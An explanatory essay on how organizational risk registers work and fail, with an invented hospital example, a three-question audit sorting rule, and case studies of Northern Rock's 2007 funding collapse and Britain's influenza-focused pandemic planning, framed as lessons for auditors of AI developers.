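# Risk registers that missed the disasters their organizations later suffered, and what they teach auditors of AI developers

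## Risk registers and the records that serve as one

A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong for an organization. Each entry usually includes an estimate of how likely the event is and how bad it would be, the name of the person responsible for it, and that person's plan for dealing with it. Companies, hospitals and governments keep such lists, or something close to them, and managers use them to decide which risks deserve money and attention.

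In January 2009, the oil company BP issued a standard that required each of its facilities to keep a register of its risks, with an action plan for managing them, according to BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). BOEMRE, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, then regulated offshore drilling in the United States. Fifteen months after BP issued the standard, the blowout of its Macondo well killed eleven men.

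Other organizations have also kept a record of their risks and later suffered a disaster. In some cases the record had no entry for the scenario that came true, in others the entry had a low score, and in others it had a high score but nobody acted on it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to write down which severe risks they track and what they do about them, and anyone who audits those documents needs to know the different ways such records go wrong.

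### One entry, field by field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a template for recording a single risk. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives the template more than two dozen fields and advises using a short summary table as the register itself, with these detailed records supporting it. Nine of the fields hold most of the important information. The entry below is for an invented hospital.

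| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Grid power fails and the backup generator does not start; operating rooms and wards go dark for an hour or more |
| Cause | Grid outage, together with a flat starter battery |
| Likelihood | 3% a year (3 on a scale of 5) |
| Impact | $10 million in harm to patients, claims and closed wards (5 on a scale of 5) |
| Score | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Owner | Head of facilities |
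| Treatment | Run the generator under full load every month; replace the battery on a fixed schedule |
| Residual risk | 0.6% a year, for a score of 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Review date | March 1 |

The hospital's scenario describes an event and its consequence. "Power problems" would be useless as a scenario because nobody can put a probability on it. The cause has its own field because treatment usually works on causes, such as the battery, which staff can change even though they can't prevent grid outages. Quinn and colleagues divide the scenario further into the source of the threat (such as a storm), the event (the outage) and the condition that lets the event do harm (the neglected battery).

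The 3% is the product of two guesses. Facilities staff expect a long outage in three years out of ten, and the generator has failed one start in ten, so 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. That calculation holds only if the cause of the outage doesn't also affect the generator. A flood that disabled both would push the figure toward 30%.

Quinn and colleagues define exposure as likelihood times impact, which here gives 0.03 × $10 million, or $300,000 a year. A billing error that costs $300,000 every year has the same exposure, though no hospital board would treat the two as equal.

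Many organizations convert both estimates to points from 1 to 5. The hospital takes its likelihood bands from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026): below 0.2% counts as 1, 0.2–1% as 2, 1–5% as 3, 5–25% as 4, and anything higher as 5. Each boundary is five times the one before, so a score made by multiplying the points doesn't change in proportion to the probability. The hospital's treatment cuts the probability by four-fifths, from 3% to 0.6%, but the score by only a third, from 15 to 10.

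A risk's score also depends on the time window. British officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of deliberate attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. Over five years, the hospital's 3% annual chance becomes 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. That falls in band 4 and gives a score of 20, even though the generator and battery haven't changed. A score is close to meaningless without its time window, and so is a comparison between registers that use different windows.

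The treatment field records how the organization chose to handle a risk. Quinn and colleagues list four options: accept the risk, avoid it, transfer it (by insurance, for example) or mitigate it. Acceptance is a legitimate choice. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's handbook for public bodies, describes it as "retaining the risk by informed decision", so there should be a record of who decided and on what evidence.

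Residual risk is the field most likely to mislead. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) takes three definitions from COSO, a body founded by US accounting associations. Inherent risk is the risk before managers do anything about it. Target residual risk is the amount the organization would prefer to carry. Actual residual risk is what remains after managers have acted. The hospital's 0.6% is a forecast that depends on the monthly test taking place. If the tests lapse in the second winter, the register still shows 10 when the actual score is 15. Quinn and colleagues guard against this by including separate places in the template for the exposure managers expect after treatment and the exposure somebody has since measured, a difference that a register with a single column for residual risk cannot show.

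A register includes a review date because equipment ages, staff leave, and an estimate that was fair in one year may be wrong in the next.

### How the score decides who sees an entry

Suppose the hospital sends entries that score 15 or more to the board and entries that score 8 to 14 to the operations director, and leaves the rest with the department that wrote them. The generator entry scores 15, so it goes to the board. If the head of facilities had estimated that the generator fails in three starts out of a hundred instead of ten, the likelihood would have been 0.9% and the score 10, and the entry would have gone to the operations director instead. A single estimate, which perhaps no one checked, can keep a risk from reaching the board even if nobody hides anything.

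Risk managers call passing a risk upward "escalation". The UK government's Orange Book asks for timely escalation "based on agreed criteria", with triggers that bring serious matters to the board faster than the normal reporting cycle would. It reserves the board's regular attention for principal risks, meaning those that could seriously damage an organization's performance or reputation. Some filter is unavoidable, since a board cannot read thousands of entries. But the filter gives a good deal of power to the person who scores the risk, who is often its owner and would also have to find the money to treat it. This arrangement is common in government as well. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition of the national register, the British departments that own a national risk also assess its likelihood and impact. Panels of outside experts then review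 the assessments, which partly remedies the problem.

Quinn and colleagues describe how staff in a large enterprise combine the registers of single systems into one for each organization, and then combine those into one for the whole enterprise. Dangers can get lost in the process. If the invented hospital belonged to a chain of ten, each with a residual risk of 0.6% a year, the chance that at least one of them would go dark in a given year would be about 6%, assuming the failures are independent. On the hospital's own scale, that is a likelihood of 4 and a score of 20. Each of the ten local entries scores 10, below the line for the board, so the chain's directors will learn of the 6% only if somebody adds up the entries.

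Some filters apply even earlier, before a risk has an entry. Officials set out the entry thresholds for Britain's internal assessment of national risks in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. They may keep a scenario under review instead of listing it if its impact would not stretch central government, if its worst plausible version has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years, or if its impact resembles that of a risk already on the list. Each rule is sensible, but a scenario may be missing from the final list because officials decided to leave it out, and their reasons are recorded in a different file.

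### The same record under other names

Few of the important records in the history of disasters are called "risk registers", but they contain much the same information, and an auditor can usually match it to the fields above.

NASA's Space Shuttle program kept hazard reports. Each one described a way the vehicle or its crew could come to harm, listed the causes and the controls against them, and classified the hazard, in some cases as an accepted risk. Engineers also logged in-flight anomalies, which were unexpected behaviors during a mission that the program was supposed to resolve, or show to be harmless, before flying again. A hazard report resembles a risk register entry written in advance, and an in-flight anomaly can show that the entry needs correcting, so the value of keeping both depends on whether someone connects them.

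Banks track risk mostly with numbers. A bank limits how much each trading desk may hold or lose, and a breach works like a high score in a register because someone senior has to look at it. The best-known number in reports to senior managers is value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. A one-day VaR of $50 million at 99% means that the bank expects to lose less than $50 million on 99 days out of 100. It doesn't show whether the loss on the remaining day would be $60 million or $6 billion. It also has no equivalent of a register's scenario field, because it summarizes thousands of possible market movements without describing any of them. Banks therefore add stress tests, which calculate the loss under one chosen event, such as a fall of a third in house prices. Together, the limits, VaR figures and stress tests hold roughly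 what a register would, spread over several documents and often several departments.

At a nuclear plant, the nearest equivalent to a risk register is the design basis, the most severe earthquake, flood or equipment failure that engineers built the plant to withstand. It sets a limit instead of rating risks on a five-point scale. Regulators in many countries now also require some analysis of more severe events. Where the plant has no further protection against such events, the operator has in effect accepted the risk, whether or not anyone signed a document saying so.

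Government risk registers come closest to the textbook form. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register for 2026 holds 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. Officials describe each one as a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and place it in a grid. The impact score is based on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. Officials revise scores when their analysis improves. For 2026 they raised the impact of a drinking water system failure to 5 after finding that the effects on essential services would be much worse than they had thought.

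### Records written for outsiders

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) page describes the register as the external version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. The public version leaves out some highly sensitive matters, so a reader who finds a danger missing from it cannot conclude that officials overlooked it.

The same caution applies even more to what companies publish for investors. US securities rules require most listed companies to include "risk factors" in their annual reports, and companies elsewhere issue similar statements. Lawyers help draft these lists with later lawsuits in mind, so they tend to be long and general, without likelihoods, owners or dates. A bank can truthfully warn that falling house prices might reduce the value of its assets without revealing how much of its capital depends on house prices. Such a statement is decent evidence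 that somebody at the company had thought of the danger, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of how large managers believed the danger to be or what they planned to do about it. For that, an auditor needs the internal record as it stood at the time.

### What an auditor does with a register

NIST describes the auditor's job as independent and formal verification. The Orange Book divides risk management into three lines: managers own the risks and the controls, a second group of specialists monitors the managers, and internal auditors assess the work of both. External auditors and inspectors are outside all three lines.

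Auditors need to check more than the register, because reading it mostly shows whether people have filled in the boxes. At the invented hospital, an auditor would count the failed starts in the generator's test log, get the outage history from the grid company, and look for invoices for batteries. She might also ask the night-shift engineer whether anyone really runs the monthly test. Any of these checks could show that the 3% is wrong. She would also look for dangers that have no entry, which is harder because nothing in the register points to them. She could start with incident reports, insurers' claims and the registers of comparable hospitals.

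Official inquiries, regulators or the organizations themselves later did a version of this work for the six cases in the table below, with the great advantage of hindsight. The losses differ greatly in kind, and the table does not put them on one scale. The Macondo figures come from BOEMRE. The space shuttle figures come from a summary of the accident board's report in the catalog of NRFSN, a wildfire research network, and include two people who died afterwards in the search for debris.

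| Organization | Disaster | Date | Scale of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Run by depositors on a British mortgage bank | September 2007 | Emergency support from the Bank of England; nationalization in February 2008 |
| UK government | COVID-19 pandemic | From early 2020 | More than 200,000 deaths in the UK |
| BP | Blowout of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico | April 20, 2010 | 11 deaths; almost five million barrels of oil over 87 days |
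| UBS | Losses on securities backed by US mortgages | 2007–2008 | Write-downs in the tens of billions of dollars; Swiss state rescue in October 2008 |
| NASA | Loss of the space shuttle Columbia | February 1, 2003 | Seven crew members and two searchers dead |
| TEPCO | Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after a tsunami | March 11, 2011 | Meltdowns in three reactors; evacuation of more than 100,000 people |

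## How to establish what a register said before the disaster

Judging whether a register failed requires knowing what it contained just before the disaster. This can be hard to establish because organizations revise their registers after an accident, and witnesses remember warnings that nobody wrote down. Official investigators mostly look for the cause of the accident, so they may quote an entry without including the rules for how managers had to respond to its score.

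### Reconstructing the record

An auditor starts by choosing a cutoff date. For an explosion, the day before works, but many disasters have no single starting day. *Roads to Ruin* (2011), a Cass Business School study for Airmic, a British association of risk managers, distinguishes sudden events, such as train crashes, from diffuse ones that emerge gradually and may have several trigger points. The run on Northern Rock falls somewhere between. The bank's traders noticed trouble in its funding market on August 9, 2007, the bank asked the Bank of England for help on September 12, and queues formed on September 14. The right cutoff is August 8, because a risk manager who raised the score for funding risk in late August would have been responding to a crisis that had already begun.

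Checking the register at one date may not be enough. If the treatment would have taken four years to build, an entry written six months before the disaster came too late to help. The auditor should therefore also check what the register contained when work on the treatment would have had to start for it to be finished before the disaster.

Next the auditor collects the documents in force on the chosen date, including the main register, the departments' registers beneath it, the list of actions with their completion dates, any signed risk acceptances, and the scoring guide. The guide matters as much as the register, because a score of 12 may require a board decision under one year's guide and no action under the next. The date in a file name is weak evidence of when a version was in force. Backup copies and the minutes of the meeting that approved the version are better evidence. Earlier versions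 are also useful because they show which entries somebody deleted or rescored.

The auditor also needs to know which parts of the organization the register covered. In *Risk Management Failures* (2008), the finance professor René Stulz gives the example of Union Bank of Switzerland, a predecessor of UBS, which in the late 1990s was building a system to combine the risks of all its traders. One very profitable group used different computers, and top managers decided to leave it alone, so the combined figures never included its risks. Soon afterwards the group lost a large amount of money.

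Finally, she keeps two files. One records what the register contained on the chosen date, and the other records what particular people knew, with a name, a date and a document for each item. A writer who says "the company knew" has usually merged the two. Stulz separates risks that a firm knew and ignored, risks that somebody in the firm knew but that never reached its risk models, and risks that nobody knew. He points out that the damage is the same whether nobody knew or one person did. But if nobody knew, the organization has to search harder, whereas if an engineer knew, it has to find out why her knowledge never became an entry.

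### Where the evidence comes from

Investigation reports are the usual starting point, because investigators can often demand documents that no journalist will see, but their limits are easy to miss. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission began its inquiry into UBS's mortgage losses by requiring the bank to investigate itself, using a questionnaire the commission had written. The commission then made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's conclusions "in all relevant aspects", according to its *Subprime Crisis* (2008). That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two inquiries that started separately. The bank's inquiry did not aim to establish any manager's individual responsibility. The commission's full report is confidential, so the public has only a sixteen-page summary, in which the commission calls the bank's stress scenarios far too optimistic "in retrospect". An auditor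 would want to see the scenarios and what their designers knew at the time.

Court exhibits are often the best evidence of what a register contained, since many are internal documents that predate the disaster. But the parties choose exhibits to win their case, and the exhibits can take years to become public. Prosecutors learned in 2012 and 2013 that TEPCO's managers had put off tsunami protection after an internal calculation in 2008, according to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a commission's ten-year review of the Fukushima accident. The public learned of it only between 2017 and 2019, through trial testimony and records that prosecutors submitted to the courts.

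Testimony is the only source for conversations and warnings that nobody wrote down, but it is also the source that memory and self-interest distort most easily. An engineer whose managers postponed his proposal may remember the estimate behind it as more certain than it was, and a manager on trial may remember it as less certain. Testimony is most useful for finding documents, for instance by asking a witness which meeting he means and who took the minutes.

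The organization's own account is the weakest source when nothing else supports it. In June 2012, TEPCO reported that its employees had never imagined such a tsunami and could not have done so. Okuyama writes that when a group inside the company prepared a more self-critical version, corporate staff objected that it would be "selling out" former managers who might face lawsuits. TEPCO published that version in 2013, but it still omitted the proposals that managers had turned down.

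The same bias appeared in sworn testimony about the Aberfan disaster. On October 21, 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The National Coal Board, which owned the heap, used up 76 days of the inquiry's time by refusing to admit liability it had conceded in private, according to a University of Oxford account of research by the political scientist Iain McLean. The board also tried to deny that earlier slides had occurred. McLean's own summary of the case separates what people knew at once, what the tribunal made public in August 1967, and what official papers added when the government opened them in 1997. Any reconstruction should carry a date because important evidence can emerge later. A careful 2014 account of Fukushima, for example, would lack the best evidence.

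When sources conflict, the auditor should generally prefer a document written before the event, for a routine purpose and with no inquiry in mind.

### The sorting rule

After obtaining the record, the auditor asks three questions in order and stops at the first "no". The examples below use the invented hospital and its generator, and assume the hospital requires treatment for every entry that scores 15 or more.

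| Question | Result if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did any entry describe the scenario? | Absent | The register lists fire and theft but no loss of power |
| Did its score trigger the organization's own requirement to act? | Underscored | The entry scores 10, so nobody has to do anything |
| Did the organization complete that action in time? | Unmitigated | The entry scores 15 and the board approves monthly tests, but staff stop running them |

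If all three answers are yes, the event happened despite a sound and completed treatment. Suppose the hospital ran every test and replaced every battery, but the generator's crankshaft broke during a storm. The register gave the remaining risk as 0.6% a year. A hospital that carries such a risk for twenty years has about an 11% chance of seeing it happen, and the register hasn't failed if it does. The treatment has to be sound because otherwise an organization could avoid blame by finishing useless work on schedule. If the hospital's own logs had shown that most failed starts came from dirty fuel, then replacing the batteries did not treat the risk, and the scenario counts as unmitigated.

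Stulz defends this fourth result with an example based on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. He imagines a fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 70, or 24.05%, which is excellent. If the managers know these odds, they have measured the risk perfectly, even if the bad year comes. If the true chance of the loss were 25%, the expected return would be only 1.25% and taking the bet would be a serious mistake, but a bad year would bring the same 70% loss.

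A loss gives an outsider some evidence about whether the managers had the odds right, although Stulz concludes that it gives none. If one fund in ten has a 25% chance of losing 70% but its managers put the chance at 1%, and the other nine correctly put theirs at 1%, a fund that has just lost 70% has about a 74% chance of being the one that erred. If only one fund in a thousand makes that error, the figure is about 2%. A disaster is a good reason to open the file, but the auditor has to judge the managers by what is in it. Stulz soundly advises looking at the information managers had when they decided, and asking whether it was flawed and whether they misused it.

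The same advice applies to the other results, because they describe the record and do not assign blame. An organization may reasonably leave out a scenario that affects no management decision, such as Stulz's example of an asteroid hitting a building. An underscored entry may also have had a fair score given the evidence at the time, even though the unlikely event then happened.

### Hard cases

A warning may exist in only one office. The Aberfan tribunal found that an engineer at the colliery company Powell Duffryn had given a copy of a memorandum about sliding waste heaps to his son, who later held a senior engineering post at the National Coal Board. The tribunal thought the disaster would probably not have happened if people had followed the memorandum, but the memorandum "was put into a drawer and forgotten until 1965" (reproduced on the American Geophysical Union's blog site, AGU 2016).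 For dates before 1965, the warning counts as absent from the register. The memorandum belongs in the file of what individuals knew, because it gave nobody a duty to respond.

That duty is a good test of whether papers outside the formal register count as entries. Shell's internal auditors twice warned that bonuses tied to oil reserves might tempt staff to overstate them, and in 2004 the company admitted overstating its reserves, by about 23% in all. The warnings went to senior executives in formal audit reports, so an auditor can treat them as entries if Shell's rules required an answer. But it isn't clear whether the executives ignored the warnings or considered them and disagreed, so the auditor can establish only that the scenario was present.

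Loose wording makes it harder to tell whether an entry covered a disaster. "Loss of power" would cover almost any dark ward, and a bank's warning about "adverse market conditions" would cover almost any loss. The auditor can ask whether someone who carried out the entry's treatment in full would have been better prepared for what happened. Suppose a hospital's entry reads "the backup generator does not start" and its treatment includes a monthly test under full load. If the hospital goes dark because the switch that connects the generator jams, the entry covers the event without mentioning a switch, because the test would probably have revealed the fault. If the generator fails because of a flood, the entry's wording fits exactly, but the scenario was absent from the register, because neither the test nor a new battery would have helped. The auditor can use the same question to judge whether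 Britain's plans for pandemic influenza covered a coronavirus.

Whether a register covered the disaster also depends on how narrowly the auditor describes it. Almost every register has an entry for "operational disruption", but almost none has one for a corroded battery terminal during a January storm. Before opening the register, the auditor should write her description in the detail a manager would have needed to choose a treatment. A colleague should classify the case separately, and the report should include both results if they differ.

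Some entries fail two questions. Suppose the hospital's entry scores 10, the operations director orders monthly tests anyway, and the tests lapse. The rule classifies the entry as underscored, with the lapsed tests noted beside it. An audit of the register puts the score first because it kept the entry from the board. If the hospital only restarted the tests, they could lapse again without the board hearing of it. An accident investigator might well put the tests first, since they are closer to the cause.

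### Earlier classifications

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) used public inquiries into three disasters to study how large-scale failures to gather and use information develop. The disasters shared features such as rigid beliefs within institutions, distracting "decoy" problems, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. Turner also described such disasters as failures of foresight that develop in stages. According to the article *Barry Turner*, people begin with accepted beliefs about hazards and precautions to match, and then events that contradict those beliefs build up unnoticed during an incubation period.

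A register is a fairly good record of the beliefs accepted in an organization. The sorting rule covers only one or two dates, so it cannot show how long the contrary evidence had been building up. To find out, an auditor has to list the incidents and outside complaints of earlier years beside each version of the register, and check whether anybody changed an entry in response.

Stulz lists six kinds of risk management failure: measuring known risks wrongly, leaving risks out, failing to communicate them to top managers, failing to monitor them, failing to manage them, and using the wrong measures. Wrong measurement usually produces an underscored entry, an omission produces an absent one, and a failure to manage leaves a risk unmitigated. The rule has no separate category for failed communication. An entry can have the highest possible score and still achieve nothing if the directors cannot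 understand the report that contains it. Under the rule, that scenario would count as unmitigated, and only the board's papers would show why.

For Cass Business School's *Roads to Ruin*, researchers wrote eighteen case studies covering 23 events, nearly all since 2000, from the collapse of Enron to a recall of pushchairs. Six of the firms collapsed, three of which survived only through state rescue or something close to nationalization. The researchers traced the crises to seven underlying weaknesses:

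- boards without the skill to control executives
- boards blind to important risks
- poor leadership on ethics and culture
- poor internal communication
- excessive complexity
- badly designed incentives
- a "glass ceiling" that stops risk staff from reporting on their superiors

These weaknesses help explain why an entry is missing or has no effect, which the sorting rule doesn't try to do. For example, risk managers rarely list their own chief executive as a hazard. At the French bank Société Générale, 75 internal alerts between June 2006 and early 2008 should have exposed Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorized trades, which lost the bank nearly €5 billion. The compliance officer could not get the attention of Kerviel's superiors.

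The study is weak evidence about registers, however. It used only public sources and derived its categories from the finished cases, starting with 24 and reducing them to 17 and then to the seven headings. It acknowledges that 23 events may be too few for robust conclusions and that some may be too different to compare. Without the internal records, it often had to rely on guesses about what a board had considered. For example, it calls it "highly improbable, in the light of events" that Railtrack, Britain's former rail infrastructure company, considered how much risk it would tolerate when it handed track maintenance to contractors. That may be right, but the outcome of a decision can't establish what the directors discussed beforehand, whereas the board's minutes and the register then in force might.

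## Was the scenario there at all? Northern Rock and Britain's pandemic planning

Before the run on Northern Rock, its directors had approved twenty stress scenarios. Fifteen of them involved liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it is due. Sir Derek Wanless, one of the directors, gave those numbers to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2007, a month after the bank ran short of liquidity and needed emergency support. He said that none of the scenarios matched what had happened.

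The first step in the sorting rule is to check whether any entry described the scenario. An auditor who did this at Northern Rock by searching for the word "liquidity" would have got the wrong answer.

### How Northern Rock paid for its mortgages

Northern Rock was a building society, owned by its savers and borrowers, until October 1, 1997, when it became a bank listed on the stock exchange. At the end of that year it had assets of £15.8 billion, and savers' deposits funded 62.7% of them. By the end of 2006 it had assets of £101 billion, and deposits funded only 22.4%. Deposits had grown from about £10 billion to about £23 billion, but the bank's lending had grown much faster, and it borrowed most of the difference in financial markets.

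| Source of funds | Share at end of 2006 | How the bank kept the money |
|---|---|---|
| Savers | 22% | Savers could leave, but few did at any one time |
| Securitization | 40% | A few large bond sales each year |
| Wholesale borrowing | 24% | About half fell due within a year |
| Covered bonds | 6% | New sales as old bonds matured |
| Capital and other items | 8% | Mostly permanent |

In a securitization, a bank moves mortgages into a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors and repays the bonds from the homeowners' payments. Northern Rock's securitization companies were called Granite. Covered bonds are also backed by mortgages, but the mortgages stay with the bank. Wholesale borrowing means loans from other banks, investment funds and large companies.

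Much of Northern Rock's securitization funding needed renewing, although it looked long-term. To shield investors from homeowners repaying early, the bank sold bonds with a range of maturities, and the shorter ones came due faster than the mortgages behind them were repaid. By the end of 2007 it had repaid about £24 billion of the £71.7 billion of Granite bonds it had sold. It therefore had to sell new bonds every year to fund its existing mortgages, and more to keep growing. In the first half of 2007 its lending to customers rose by £10.7 billion. It made only a few large bond sales a year because that was cheaper, and the next one, for £5 billion, was due on September 17.

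### Why several markets looked safer than one

The directors had two reasons for thinking this was safe. First, the share of Northern Rock's borrowers who were behind on their payments was less than half the industry average, so the board expected investors to keep buying its bonds even if they became wary of riskier lenders. Second, the bank borrowed in several markets, and the directors thought that if one closed it could use the others.

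The second belief also affected how much insurance the bank bought. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, paid banks millions of dollars a year for the right to borrow from them in an emergency. Northern Rock had much less of this cover in proportion to its debts. Its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, told MPs that it needed less because its funding was more diverse than Countrywide's.

Suppose each of three markets has a 5% chance of closing to a bank in any year. All three will close in the same year about once in 8,000 years if the closures are independent, but about once in 20 years if whatever closes one also closes the others. Borrowing in several markets protects a bank only against trouble that stays in one of them. Northern Rock's markets all depended on financial institutions being willing to lend to a mortgage bank, so a general loss of confidence could close them together.

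### August 9 to September 17, 2007

The trouble began outside Northern Rock. The Bank of England (2007) described how banks had set up separate vehicles that held securities and paid for them with short-term debt. When investors stopped buying that debt, the banks faced obligations to the vehicles and had to keep assets they had expected to sell. They didn't know how much cash they would need, so some hoarded it, which hurt banks that relied on borrowing from other institutions. The quality of Northern Rock's mortgages made little difference, because its lenders were worried about their own cash needs.

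Northern Rock noticed the closure on August 9, and on August 13 it told its regulator that it would be in difficulty if the markets stayed shut. From August 16 it looked for a larger bank to buy it. One high street bank showed interest for a few days but wanted a Bank of England loan that the Chancellor of the Exchequer said could have been as much as £30 billion. The search ended on September 10 without a firm offer. Northern Rock had enough wholesale funding to last until September 17, the date of a planned bond sale that it could no longer make.

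At 8:30 pm on September 13, the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency support, and queues formed outside branches the next day, according to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. Savers withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009), before the government said on September 17 that it would guarantee their deposits. The run came at the end of the crisis, after the bank's professional lenders had refused to lend for five weeks. Most savers learned of the problem only because the Bank of England had to step in.

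### The missing scenario

Two of the fifteen liquidity scenarios involved particular trouble with securitization. The bank had also tested its business against a 40% fall in house prices. But The Independent's *Rock chiefs say they were victims of circumstance* reported that Applegarth told MPs the bank had not tested the sudden freezing of global markets, which he called "the event deemed implausible". *Rock risks 'were not foreseeable'*, a BBC story preserved by News Sniffer, reported that he conceded the bank had never tested a market closure that was both rapid and long-lasting.

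The house-price test is demanding, but it measures only whether the bank could absorb its losses if borrowers stopped repaying. In August 2007 the borrowers were still repaying, but the bank's own lenders stopped funding it.

Duration mattered as much as the number of markets. The chairman, Matt Ridley, told the committee that liquidity had also fallen sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only for days, and the bank had coped well. Since 1996, the rules for British banks had similarly required a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive the first week of a crisis without new wholesale borrowing. Northern Rock lasted 39 days, more than five times as long as the rules required, before it ran out of liquidity.

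The scenario was absent under the sorting rule. An auditor might describe it as "every market we borrow in closes at once and stays closed for three months", without mentioning American mortgages or August.

Applegarth's word "deemed" needs a follow-up question, because it doesn't show whether anyone at Northern Rock considered the scenario before the hearing. Somebody may have proposed it and the directors rejected it, in which case the minutes should show their reasons and an auditor could assess them. Or nobody may have raised it until the hearing, in which case the bank needed a better way of finding scenarios.

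### What the regulator knew

In 2006, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks. Early that year, one of its review panels put Northern Rock on the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

The FSA reviewed Northern Rock's stress tests in May 2007 because the bank had applied to use its own models to calculate its capital under Basel II, an international set of banking rules. The FSA approved the application on June 29, which cut the weight the rules gave the bank's home loans from 50% to 15%. At the standard 8% requirement, the capital required for £100 of mortgages fell from £4 to £1.20. On July 25 the bank announced a 30.3% increase in its interim dividend. Capital absorbs losses on loans but can't replace funding that lenders withdraw, so the approval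 showed little about whether the bank could survive if funding markets closed.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told MPs that in July the FSA had said it was very unhappy with the bank's scenarios and had asked for further liquidity tests. Applegarth remembered the request as mainly about loan losses, such as those from a 40% fall in house prices. A letter or meeting note from July 2007 would be better evidence than either man's memory. If Sants was right, the FSA knew by August 8, the cutoff date for this case, that the bank's liquidity scenarios were inadequate, and it had approved the bank's capital models anyway.

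*FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reported that Sir Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, said it had been "nearly impossible" to predict the consequences of the credit crunch, but admitted that the stress tests had left out a general crisis in credit markets. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) summarizes a harsher review by the FSA's internal auditors, who found that supervisors had not followed up rigorously on the weakness of the business model, that line managers had not checked the supervisors' work adequately, and that too few people had worked on the bank. The FSA accepted that its supervision had not been rigorous enough to challenge the board, although it mainly blamed the directors.

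The Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". For an auditor, a regulator's approval is evidence only about the questions the regulator asked. The FSA had asked about a week without borrowing and about losses on loans.

### Was the closure foreseeable?

The directors argued that nobody could have foreseen the freeze. *Northern Rock chiefs face Treasury committee* reported that Applegarth told MPs it was "wholly unexpected" and that more than 150 European banks had turned to the European Central Bank for funding. The economist Willem Buiter partly supported the directors. He would have expected a test of some of the bank's markets closing, but they had never all closed before, and he thought only an "ultra" stress test would have captured that.

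The committee concluded that the board had chosen the strategy and was responsible for its failure. Labour and Capital's *Treasury select committee report on Northern Rock* (2008) quotes a paragraph in which the MPs blamed the bank's reliance on short- and medium-term wholesale funds without enough insurance or a standby facility. By this argument, the directors needed only to have asked what the bank would do if it could not borrow, not to have predicted August 2007.

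There is good evidence that they could have asked. Northern Rock had been a building society until 1997, and building societies were not allowed to rely on wholesale funding as heavily as the bank did, so rule-makers had already treated that dependence as a danger. In April 2007 the Bank of England warned that banks' growing use of wholesale funds could be a risk if markets became less liquid. Ridley told MPs that this warning had influenced the board. The bank had started to take deposits in Denmark and had tried to sell some of its other loans, but it kept expanding its mortgage lending.

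The committee's case is weaker on how much insurance would have helped. On August 17, Countrywide drew $11.5 billion (roughly £6 billion) from banks it had paid for this kind of insurance. A credit line of that size would have covered Northern Rock's failed £5 billion bond sale. But Northern Rock also had about £12 billion of wholesale borrowing due within a year, or about £1 billion a month if repayments were evenly spread, so the remaining £1 billion or so would have lasted about another month. That might have been long enough to find a buyer. To withstand a long market closure, the bank would have needed to grow more slowly and raise more money from savers, starting years earlier. The scenarios in use in 2003 or 2004 therefore matter at least as much as those of 2007.

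### Britain's two kinds of outbreak

British officials had thought about pandemics for longer than Northern Rock's directors had thought about frozen markets. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

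Officials had long treated an influenza pandemic as a significant risk and planned for it. They covered other new diseases in a separate scenario modeled on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2003. They expected no more than around 200 deaths in Britain under that scenario, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023.

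The term "emerging infectious disease" describes Covid-19 exactly, and the virus that causes it is a close relative of the SARS virus. But the assumption about how far it would spread was wrong. SARS had been fairly easy to contain, so officials who used it as their template were planning for either a small outbreak of a new disease or a large outbreak of influenza. The disease that arrived in 2020 matched neither scenario, because it was new and could spread as widely as influenza.

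Hallett called the choice of SARS "a significant error" because it implied that diseases other than influenza would never spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Officials who accepted that had no reason to prepare for a non-influenza pandemic, and the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with influenza. Hallett found that the strategy gave too little thought to preventing the disease from spreading and to the social and economic harm the response could cause. Ministers and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

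The narrow choice of scenario also limited what people practiced. Before 2020, nobody had run an exercise on mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns, according to *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024). An influenza exercise can show whether hospitals could cope with a surge of patients, but it won't show that the country can't trace contacts on a large scale if the plan never calls for tracing.

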